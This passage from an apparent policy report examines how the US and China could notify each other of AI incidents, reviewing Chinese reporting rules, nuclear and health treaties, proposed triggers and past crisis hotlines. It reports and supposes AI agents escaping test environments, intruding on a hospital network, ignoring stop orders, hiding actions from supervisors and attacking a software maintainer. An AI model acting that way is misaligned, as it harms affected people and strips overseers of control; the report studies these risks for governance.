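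Penalties for failing to report come from existing laws and are heavier if a late, incomplete or false report leads to serious harm. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. Under the old Cybersecurity Law, a company that refused to correct a failing, or whose failing caused harm, faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), according to draft penalty guidelines from the Beijing police. China's legislature amended the law on 28 October 2025, according to a guide by Japan's trade promotion agency (JETRO, 2026). The amended law raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for the most serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

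### AI incidents inside and outside the rules

The hospital in Chengdu would have to report the American agent's intrusion if the damage reached one of the thresholds. Deleted appointment records and a few dozen cancelled operations might not be enough. If the agent had also copied the records of a million patients, the hospital would have four hours to report, or one hour if the authorities had designated its systems as critical infrastructure. Like the proposed American cyber rule, the Chinese rule mainly produces reports from victims.

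Suppose an AI agent that a Chinese company is testing breaks into an Ohio hospital's network. The US government would most want a warning from the Chinese government in a case like this, but it is doubtful that the company would have to report the facts to Chinese authorities. The company's own network would be undamaged, and it could argue that harm to an American hospital has no negative effect on China. The Measures separately require operators to report suspected crimes to the police, but the company might not regard its own test as a crime.

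The theft of model weights is easier to bring under the rules because stolen data counts as harm. Nobody has to be hurt first, whereas the American state laws require that. Whether the theft is "relatively large" depends on what the weights are worth or on whether the authorities treat them as important to national security. A frontier model costs far more than five million yuan to train, though a company that still has its own copy might claim a much smaller loss.

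The Measures don't cover near misses, because nothing has been harmed. They also don't cover most forms of loss of control that involve no breach. For example, an agent might ignore an order to stop and keep running on servers its developer had rented lawfully, or hide its actions from the engineers supervising it. In either case the developer would have a serious safety problem but arguably no cybersecurity incident.

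### Rules and guidance written for AI

The main binding rules on AI services concern what models produce. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. These duties could alert the authorities to misuse, such as an attempt to plan a cyberattack with a chatbot. But the rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to a model that a company is still testing internally.

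The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, contains a new article on AI that commits the state to stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article does not give companies a separate duty to report AI incidents.

China's closest thing to an AI incident standard is an emergency response guide for generative AI services, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in September 2025. The guide divides incidents into ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), and grades them by the importance of the service or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. AI Safety in China gives examples of the top two of the guide's four levels: large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Providers should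 report incidents in the top three levels immediately and those in the lowest level routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The research firm Trivium China, in *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), classified the guide as a content control standard, although it also covers cyberattacks. None of these descriptions mentions a model escaping its developer's control.

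The first edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, issued in 2024, recommended tracking and sharing AI safety incidents, according to AI Safety in China's *2024 in Review*. Version 2.0, issued in September 2025 with CNCERT and under the CAC's guidance, added a system for grading risks. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which replaced it a year later, makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and has an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. Its preface warns that AI systems are beginning to improve themselves and that their development might move beyond human control. The framework is not law, so companies need not follow its recommendations unless a regulator makes them binding. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic Risk*, a conference paper on how China is extending its emergency system to advanced AI, found that concrete mechanisms for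 prevention and early warning were still under development.

The table compares the binding rules with the emergency plan, which is an instruction to officials more than a regulation of companies.

| | Cybersecurity incident Measures | Generative AI Interim Measures | National Emergency Response Plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Network operators in China | Providers of public generative AI services | The organisation involved, then local officials |
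| Trigger | Incident graded relatively large or above | Illegal content or illegal use | Event that causes or could cause serious harm to society |
| Deadline | 1, 2 or 4 hours | No fixed number of hours | No fixed number of hours; at once if it could become major |
| Recipient | Provincial cyberspace office; for critical infrastructure, the sector's department and the police | Relevant authorities | Local Party committee or government |
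| Onward within China | 30 minutes or 1 hour for the top two grades | No provision | Upwards through each level of government |
| Onward to a foreign government | No provision | No provision | No provision in the published text |

Some Chinese institutions have proposed measures to fill the gap in the last row of the table. A report from the World Internet Conference, a body with close ties to the CAC, recommended cross-border early warning and international emergency protocols that could include suspending risky experiments, according to AI Safety in China. No known Chinese rule specifies who may approve sending a company's report abroad.

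### The agencies that would receive a report

The CAC has the strongest claim to handle an AI incident, since it coordinates cybersecurity reports nationally and requires security assessments of the large models behind public services. Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, holds a post in the Party commission above the CAC, so Asia Society expects the CAC's AI threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly.

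However, the CAC might not be the first agency to receive a report. Reports on critical infrastructure go to the police and to the department responsible for the sector. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has its own emergency plan for data security incidents in industry and information technology, which also uses four grades. A company may therefore have to follow its sector's rules as well as the CAC's. Incidents that involve state secrets follow separate procedures, so a theft from a military AI project might never be reported through the civilian system.

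The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China in international talks on AI but receives no company reports under these rules. The CAC must promptly inform the "relevant departments" of some reports, but the ministry would depend on the CAC to count it as one of them. Asia Society judges that the ministry lacks the technical staff to assess a model's risks. China has no direct equivalent of CAISI to help it. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of research institutions, only some of which test models.

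Senior officials seem to consider the present arrangements incomplete. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for an AI safety supervision platform and better risk warnings. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that on 1 September a CAC official, Wang Lihong, had warned that frontier models at several technology companies had escaped their test environments and entered outside systems.

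### What Chinese developers have disclosed

Outside researchers reported the first publicly known case of runaway agents linked to Chinese technology. On 14 October 2026 Swarmchasers, an international group of AI safety researchers, said that agents apparently running on Tencent's cloud service had left their test environment between 28 September and 8 October. The agents tried 2,818 times to get data such as the usual entrances to parks, museums and zoos from Amap, a mapping service owned by Tencent's rival Alibaba. They also used a public security-scanning service to run code remotely. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had got past Amap's main defences against automated access, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线*.

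Tencent's AI division confirmed two days later that models on its platform had browsed the web unexpectedly. It said the models came from a third party and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination. The company made the statement on X, which China blocks. The confirmation came 18 days after the activity began, sooner than most American disclosures in 2026, but Tencent was responding to other people's findings.

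It is not publicly known whether Tencent, Alibaba or the agents' owner had told the CAC before 14 October. The rules probably did not require them to, since the agents did little damage and the Measures do not cover near misses. If nobody reported the Tencent agents, the Chinese government may have first read about them in the same document as the American government did. Companies can report confidentially, and the CAC is not known to have published a count of AI incidents. The lack of other public cases is therefore poor evidence that Chinese models have behaved better than American ones.

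## Deciding which incidents warrant telling another government

Officials who receive a company's report must decide whether to tell the other government, and the reporting triggers in their own laws are a poor guide. Suppose a frontier model escapes its developer's control in a California factory and a robot injures a worker. The developer must report the injury to the state, but the Chinese government could do nothing with the news because the danger was confined to the factory. California probably doesn't require a report of the near miss at the Chengdu hospital, but China could use that news because its police may already be looking for a spy.

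Domestic reporting triggers are mostly based on harm that has already happened. Notifying another government is useful if that government would then act differently, for instance by disconnecting a network or delaying retaliation.

The two countries also measure harm differently, China partly by the length of an outage and California by casualties and damage. If each government applied its own rule to the channel, Beijing might report a short power failure but hear nothing about an American port shut for a week. It could then reasonably wonder what else Washington was leaving out. A court can settle what "catastrophic risk" means in California, but no court has authority over both governments, so they need a trigger that duty officers in either capital would interpret the same way.

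### The nuclear convention of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after staff at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It took effect a month later and has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

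The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as printed by the Centre for International Law, requires a state to give notice when an accident at a listed kind of facility releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect radiological safety in another state. The duty applies even if no one is injured, and it covers private companies under the state's jurisdiction as well as the state's own facilities. A similar clause for AI would require the United States to warn about an American company's agent even if the agent was running on a rented server in Singapore.

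A state must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected of the accident's nature, time and place. It must then promptly supply what it knows about the facility, the assumed or established cause, the make-up of the release, the weather that will carry it, the results of monitoring and the protective measures taken or planned. It has to give only the data "as then available", so it may not wait until its information is complete. It must send updates at intervals until the emergency ends, and every party must keep a point of contact available at all times.

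The Convention sets no deadline in hours for giving notice, and the government with the accident judges whether the release could matter abroad. A government that would rather keep quiet can decide that the wind will carry the release away from its neighbours. The treaty provides no penalty for failing to notify, and a state may opt out of binding arbitration and the International Court of Justice when it joins. The list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons, although "any nuclear reactor wherever located" would on its face include one in a submarine. States may give notice of other accidents if they choose. The duty also does not cover a reactor that nearly melts down but is never likely to release radioactive material, even if neighbouring countries run the same design.

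Fallout gave other countries their own evidence of the Chernobyl accident, and the isotopes in it pointed to a reactor. An AI agent may leave only a few lines in a log. A notification trigger for AI incidents would therefore have to work with even less outside evidence than the nuclear trigger.

### Four questions about an outbreak

The International Health Regulations cover a wider and less predictable range of events. The 1969 version applied to three diseases. The 2005 version covers any illness or medical condition that could threaten human health, whatever its origin (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*). States must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of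 disease and may need a coordinated response.

Few officials could apply that definition under pressure, so they work through four questions in a flowchart, WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

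An event requires notification if the answer to at least two of the questions is yes. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype requires notification regardless of the answers. If an event doesn't meet the threshold, officials are supposed to reassess it when they learn more.

The state has 24 hours to notify WHO after assessing the event. National authorities should assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a warning can take three days after the news reaches the capital without anyone breaking a rule. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces amendments that the World Health Assembly adopted in June 2024. Under these amendments, a government that lacks the information to answer the questions "should" keep WHO advised and consult it, where the old text said "may".

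In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues (2011) tested whether governments would give the same answers about ten invented events, including a case of polio, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease and arsenic in drinking water. They sent the events to the offices in 193 countries that deal with WHO, and 142 replied. Seven experts judged the same events, and the researchers accepted an expert verdict if at least five agreed.

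The experts would have notified WHO of five events, and a median of 82 per cent of the national offices agreed (range 76 to 91 per cent). Median agreement was 51 per cent, about what chance would produce, for the four events the experts would not have notified. The experts were split over the foot-and-mouth outbreak. A typical office correctly classified four of the five notifiable events and two of the four others.

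The offices also did not always follow the instrument's rule that two yes answers mean notifying. At least once, 64 per cent of them either answered yes to two questions and decided not to notify, or notified without two yeses. This happened in 15 per cent of all assessments. Much of the disagreement came from the question about international spread, whose wording leaves open how imminent the risk has to be. In one scenario, an unexplained pneumonia that had killed health workers could plausibly spread around the world, but perhaps not imminently. An AI trigger worded as "could affect another country" would cause the same trouble, since almost any program on the internet could do so.

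These results come from a questionnaire, where a needless notification has no consequences and may look more responsible than silence. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012) tested the four questions on real events in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*. An investigator applied the questions to 175 past events, using only what was known at the time, and three experts then judged with hindsight which had been of international concern. The questions flagged 124 events, including 44 of the 46 that had been of international concern. The other 80 were false alarms. Judgements of seriousness matched hindsight only half the time, whereas predictions of travel and trade restrictions matched it in 96 per cent of cases.

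Edelstein and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile as long as notifications stay few, because missing a dangerous outbreak does more harm than checking a harmless one. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* reports that by December 2011, four and a half years after the regulations took effect, WHO had posted only 24 American events on its secure site, half of them associated with influenza. The instrument seems to guide decisions. In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 76 per cent of respondents who had notified WHO said they relied on the instrument mostly or completely.

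### Triggers proposed for AI

The experts VOA interviewed would start the process at different points. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, which an engineer can check in a log. But OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, so this trigger could produce many messages about minor incidents. Kyle Chan's focus on grave harm would produce far fewer messages. In Chengdu, Triolo's trigger would be met when the agent entered the network, and Chan's would be met when the hospital stopped operating on patients. Melanie Sisson's two categories, accidents and deliberate attacks, set no minimum level of harm.

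Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), set the threshold for notification between access to a system and actual damage. An incident qualifies if it is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property seriously enough to require an urgent, large-scale response. Because danger is enough, officials need not wait for a death. "Large-scale" is harder to apply, and an incident at a single hospital might not qualify. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. Three proposed tiers would determine when officials use the channel and how it operates in each case. Notification would be voluntary, and messages would contain technical facts, with disputes about attribution left to other venues.

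*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Like the health regulations, it has a short list of events that are always notifiable. Officials first check that AI helped cause the event and that no exclusion applies. They then escalate at once, whether or not anyone has been hurt, if a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights have leaked, or if its developer has lost control of it. The reasoning is that there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may know that its weights have leaked but not who is using them or what they are attacking.

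For everything else, officials consider whether to group the event with earlier ones that had the same cause. They then assess how severe it is, whether containing it needs international help, whether the damage is permanent and, if it was a near miss, what they learned from it. Finally, they choose to "escalate", "alert" (share information or offer support) or "discard".

Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten incidents, which produced five escalations, two alerts and three discards. One of the alerts is puzzling because the researchers chose the case to represent loss of control, which is supposed to bring immediate escalation. In that case, a coding agent had publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its work, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model. Whether the proposal works as intended therefore depends on what "control" means, and two governments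 would have to agree on that.

Severity is no easier to define. Gomez and colleagues use a five-level scale on which level 4 is severe and level 5 catastrophic. When people used the chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour, the harm reached only level 3 in any category, and the scale has no way to add categories together. The researchers still classed the case as "escalate" after considering the images as one cluster. That was probably right, but they had to rely on their own judgement rather than the scale.

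Other scales rely on numbers. The EU's rules for technology failures in finance use several at once, including more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and effects in at least two member states. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the top tier of China's plan for natural disasters. Such figures are useful after an incident, but a warning has to use a forecast, because the other government will have heard about the incident by the time officials have counted 50 deaths.

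Some harms have no clear beginning. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, so a trigger based on harm would be met every day. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud. For a US–China emergency line, excluding such harms, as Elmgren and Koh do, seems wiser, because officials can discuss a trend at the next meeting of the dialogue.

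### Near misses, stolen weights, attacks by states and military systems

Notifying another government of every near miss would swamp the channel. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes a domestic rule under which any event that weakens a claim in a system's "national security case" must be reported within 24 hours. The escape in Chengdu would qualify, since it disproves a claim that the test environment was secure. But using the same rule for notifying Beijing would give it a running list of the weaknesses in American models. Gomez and colleagues would send an alert only if the near miss reveals a fault that could affect other systems or countries. There is a case for adding any near miss that left traces on the other country's networks, however harmless, because its security services may misread them.

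Theft of model weights belongs on most lists of incidents to report to another government. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a US–China "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and Elmgren and Koh include thefts by third parties. If criminals have copied a model, the original owner cannot recall the copies, but another government can look for servers running them and prepare for the attacks the model makes possible. If the thief works for the government being notified, the notice only reveals that the theft has been detected. Officials who don't know who took the weights will have to weigh these two possibilities, and a rule that required notice of every theft would probably be abandoned the first time they had to apply it.

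The same problem arises with attacks by states. Elmgren and Koh would send clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state through other mechanisms. Gomez and colleagues leave intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely establish it in the first hours, and the health regulations likewise apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. In one of Gomez and colleagues' ten cases, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool, for espionage in several countries, and the result under their framework was "escalate". But Washington is unlikely to use a safety channel to inform Beijing of an operation it blames on Beijing. Officials can combine the two positions by deciding whether to send the first message based on the incident's effects, then moving the matter elsewhere once the evidence points to a government. Until then, the channel may be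 most useful for asking questions such as "is this yours?"

The danger of misreading is greatest with military systems. A commentary in Lawfare, an American site on national security law, describes a hypothetical American autonomous system that malfunctions in the South China Sea. The US military would want China to know that the system's movements were unintended. Gomez and colleagues defer to existing legal exclusions, so the framework excluded their military case, which concerned software that Israel reportedly used to choose targets. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose separate military and civilian subgroups, with existing defence channels adapted for military AI in the physical world. That division makes sense for routine work, but in an emergency the civilian duty officer should still accept a message about a drone and pass it on,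 because the sender may not know which kind of system has failed.

An incident may begin outside both countries. In Lawfare's other example, China learns that a leading laboratory in a third country has lost control of an advanced system. According to a WHO brief, the health regulations require states to tell WHO within 24 hours of receiving evidence of certain risks outside their own territory. An AI agreement could include the same rule, although a government might have to reveal how it learned of the incident.

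### How likely must a serious incident be?

Even with a perfect definition of a reportable incident, officials will be uncertain whether a particular event meets it. They risk staying silent about something serious or raising an alarm about something trivial, and whether they should tell the other government depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that an incident is serious. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed warning, each measured against the correct decision. If officials notify, they make a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If they stay silent, the expected cost is *pM*. Notifying is cheaper when

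(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*.

Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), and therefore

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed warning does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, officials should send a warning if they see at least a 1/51 chance, or about 2 per cent, that it is needed. They should therefore send one even if they think it is 98 per cent likely to be unnecessary. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent.

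*M* is easy to overestimate because it covers only the harm that a warning would have prevented, which may be much less than the total damage. If an agent has wrecked a power station and then stopped, a warning can no longer save the power station, though it might prevent a retaliatory strike. *M* is much larger for an agent that has done nothing yet but holds the passwords to ten power stations. This is another reason why past harm is a poor trigger.

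The threshold for telling another government also depends on whose losses officials count. In Chengdu, most of the harm falls on Chinese patients, while Washington bears the embarrassment and the loss of secrets. An American official who counts only American losses will set a higher threshold than one who counts both countries'. Two governments that expect to give and receive warnings about equally often would both gain from agreeing on the lower threshold in advance.

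### Rare events and graded alerts

Serious incidents will be rare among the reports that reach a government, so even officials who screen reports well can end up sending other governments mostly notifications about less serious ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose officials receive 200 reports in a year, two of which concern serious incidents. If they pass on 90 per cent of the serious reports and 5 per cent of the others, they will send an average of 1.8 notifications about serious incidents and 9.9 about the rest. About 15 per cent of their notifications will then concern serious incidents.

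The other government would see five or six false alarms for every real one and might conclude that its counterparts were careless or acting in bad faith. Yet they would be doing well by the warning rule, because about 15 per cent of their warnings would be real, far above the rule's 2 per cent threshold. The table compares their screening with three other policies, counting a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed warning as 50.

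| Policy (invented figures) | Notifications | Share serious | Serious incidents missed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send nothing | 0 | none | 2 | 100 |
| Pass on 90% of serious reports, 5% of others | 11.7 | 15% | 0.2 | 19.9 |
| Pass on 99% of serious reports, 20% of others | 41.6 | 5% | 0.02 | 40.6 |
| Send everything | 200 | 1% | 0 | 198 |

The looser screening adds about 30 notifications to the stricter policy, and only 0.6 per cent of those are serious, which is below the threshold. The threshold applies to each notification, so the added ones should not be sent, even though the overall rate under the looser screening, 5 per cent, is above it. If a missed warning meant a loss of 500 units instead of 50, the looser screening would be better, with a loss of about 50 units against 110 for the stricter policy.

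An AI trigger as broad as the health instrument would do badly. Edelstein and colleagues found that the health instrument caught 96 per cent of important events but also flagged 62 per cent of unimportant ones. At those rates, the 200 reports would produce about 125 notifications, only two of them serious, at a total cost of 127 units, which is worse than sending nothing. The comparison is a little unfair, because health officials discard many obviously minor events before applying the four questions, as AI officials would also have to do.

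Better screening helps, and so does reducing the harm done by false alarms. A needless technical note about checking some server addresses does little harm, but a needless message that gets a president out of bed does a great deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a missed warning does 50 units of harm at every level, and that a false alarm does one unit as a technical note, ten as an urgent warning and 50 as a call between leaders. The thresholds for sending them are then about 2, 17 and 50 per cent. The typical notification in the example, at 15 per cent, should go out as a technical note. If the next set of logs raises the probability to 40 per cent, officials should send an urgent warning, but they should not arrange a call between leaders unless it rises above 50 per cent.

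The two governments would need to agree on what the recipient should do at each grade. For a technical note, the recipient might search its logs and reply within hours. For an urgent warning, it might disconnect the systems named in the message. Each message should include the sender's probability estimate, even if rough, and a deadline for the sender to upgrade or withdraw the message. Without that deadline, ten of the year's twelve notes would stay open, and the officials receiving them would have to guess which ones.

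## How earlier crisis channels performed

A warning that meets the threshold is useful only if someone on the other side takes it. Governments have been building lines for urgent messages since the 1960s, and these differ in what they carry, who answers, how fast, and whether anyone uses them outside crises. Washington and Moscow mostly exchanged written messages, which duty staff could receive at any hour. Washington and Beijing built their lines mainly so that senior officials could talk, and in several crises the Chinese side did not want to.

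### The hotline of 1963 and the rules of 1971

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its urgent cables to a telegraph messenger, and the ambassador could only hope that he wouldn't stop on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct line in August 1963. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, it was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone of popular belief, and the American end was in the Pentagon. The two countries chose text over voice because it gave leaders time to read before responding, whereas calls would have depended on hurried translation. The line cut the time leaders needed to reach each other from hours to minutes.

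Operators at both ends tested the line every hour with passages of literature and other harmless text. Its first serious use came in June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Robert McNamara, then US defense secretary, later said that the line still ended in the Pentagon when the first Soviet message arrived, and that his staff had to connect it to the White House. Four years of hourly tests had not exposed the problem because they checked only the link between the operators.

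Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in the Mediterranean. The US Navy sent aircraft towards it, which Soviet or Egyptian observers could have mistaken for an American attack on Egypt. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed the message to Cairo. A good AI warning would similarly explain an action that looks hostile while it is still under way, and would reach someone who knows whom to tell.

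*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that leaders went on to use the hotline dozens of times, and that in 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it "invaluable in major crises". Using it did not always get leaders what they wanted. The Soviet Union replied to American hotline messages about its 1979 invasion of Afghanistan but continued the invasion.

In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also agreed to give immediate notice if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. Each would announce in advance any missile launch that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction. They would use the hotline for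 urgent messages.

These triggers depend on the risk of a misunderstanding rather than on casualties, so they cover near misses that could look like attacks. The rule on warning systems also requires a government to report something happening to it that it may not understand. There is no well-known case in which either side used the rule on weapons accidents, so we can learn more from its wording than from its use.

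### Notifications every day, and a cyber message in 2016

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the next year in the State Department and in Moscow. Duty officers there exchange messages in fixed formats at any hour. A State Department official runs the American centre, with a senior military officer as deputy, according to Elmgren and Koh. Under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, about six a day, on matters such as moving a missile from one base to another. Nobody needed a president's permission to accept one, because the treaty had already defined what each kind of message meant.

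Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, and those notifications stopped. It continued to announce its long-range missile launches, as a separate 1988 agreement requires, and these announcements are the messages most likely to prevent a false alarm. Most of the other messages ended because of a political dispute, despite twelve years of daily use.

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too. Either government could ask about malicious activity that seemed to come from the other's territory. The two governments also set up a telephone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

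On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, the Obama administration sent Moscow a message through the centres. The administration had detected malicious activity from servers in Russia aimed at American election systems, and it warned that interference would be unacceptable. According to American press accounts, Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but answered only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

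The equipment worked and the duty officers did their jobs. But the centres had earned their reputation by passing on facts that neither side disputed, and this message was an accusation against the recipient. Moscow could acknowledge receipt within a day because doing so conceded nothing. American officials could not tell from the acknowledgement whether the activity would stop before polling day.

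### A notice that did not reach the radar station

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia and other countries about the launch in December. The notice reached the Russian government, but nobody passed it to the operators of the early-warning radar in the far north, who saw a large rocket climbing from a region where American submarines patrolled.

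The operators reported a possible missile. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had activated the briefcase used to authorize a nuclear strike. Within minutes Russian officers could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen, in the Arctic. Some former officials count those minutes among the most dangerous of the nuclear age, while sceptics doubt that Russian commanders ever believed a single rocket was an attack.

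On either view, the sender did what it was supposed to do. It gave accurate notice weeks in advance, but the notice did not get from the office that received it to the radar operators who needed it. The same could happen if Washington told the foreign ministry in Beijing about the agent in the Chengdu hospital and nobody told the police already searching for a spy. A sender can ask a foreign ministry to confirm receipt, but that would not have helped the radar operators.

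Three years after the rocket, Yeltsin and President Bill Clinton agreed to share early-warning data. In 2000 their governments signed a memorandum to set up a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would work side by side, but the centre never opened.

### Directories of cyber contacts

A list of people to call is a cheaper arrangement. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China, agreed in 2013 that each government would nominate a contact for cyber incidents. The United Nations opened a worldwide directory in May 2024, and more than 100 governments have named diplomatic or technical contacts for it. Staff at both organisations send test messages to see whether the contacts respond.

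A communication check of this kind finds dead addresses and officials who have changed jobs, and it would probably have exposed an inbox like the one at Services Australia. A reply to a test is weaker evidence of how the contact would perform in a crisis, because answering carries no risk and needs no one else's decision. A high response rate would show that the list is up to date, but the people on it might still be unable to get a network disconnected at three in the morning.

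### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, announced a leaders' hotline at their Washington summit in 1997, and their foreign ministers confirmed it in April 1998. Clinton said the hotline would make it easier "to confer at a moment's notice". The Defense Telephone Link followed in 2008, after years of American requests, and the two sides added video in 2015.

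The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015), an annex that the two militaries agreed in September 2015, keeps 48 hours as the normal notice for a call on the defence link but allows either side to request a call without notice in a crisis. The recipient should reply in writing within 24 hours. If the requested official is unavailable, either side may propose someone more junior, and the two sides should preferably complete the call within 48 hours of the first proposal. Several accounts of the link mention the 48-hour notice requirement, and Elmgren and Koh cite it as a reason the link would be too slow for AI incidents.

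The exception makes the link faster than its reputation suggests, but in the Chengdu case a reply after 23 hours would meet the standard and could still come too late to be of much use. The mechanism is also voluntary, and the annex allows the reply to be a refusal.

The written request could be more useful than the call itself, because it has to state the reason for the call. The caller can put the main facts there, and the other side will have them even if it refuses to talk.

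In September 2015, the two governments agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity. They also promised a hotline for problems with these requests and set it up in 2016. This arrangement comes closest to letting one government ask the other whether it is responsible for an incident, but no publicly known crisis has tested it.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed in January 1998, provides for meetings instead of calls, where US and Chinese officers discuss recent encounters between ships and aircraft and how to make them safer. Beijing called off the talks in August 2022, and the two sides resumed them in Hawaii in April 2024. In 2026 they met in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how both militaries had followed their rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and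 in the air, and exchanged ideas on topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

Godek and Elmgren take the maritime talks as evidence that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it is regular and narrow and both see practical value in it. The talks have lasted 28 years, which supports this view. But the talks stopped during the most dangerous part of that period, so their survival is better evidence for a forum that reviews incidents afterwards than for a hotline that has to work during a crisis.

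The working group on military crisis communication dates from 2020 and held its fourth meeting in November 2026. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* relays the Pentagon's account of that meeting from the South China Morning Post. The account mentions additional channels and faster exchange of information but no specific agreement.

### What happened to the calls

The four best-known cases in China's record with crisis channels are more varied than the unanswered calls writers often describe, and the differences matter for explaining them.

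On 7 May 1999, American aircraft taking part in NATO's war over Kosovo bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government called a mistake. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered, and Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang refused for several days to take Clinton's call. Evidence from the time suggests that Clinton offered to talk and got no reply. The White House press secretary, Joe Lockhart, said at a briefing that Clinton had sent a diplomatic message offering to talk by telephone whenever Jiang was ready. *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis*, a Los Angeles Times column published on 12 May, reported that the hotline had gone unused.

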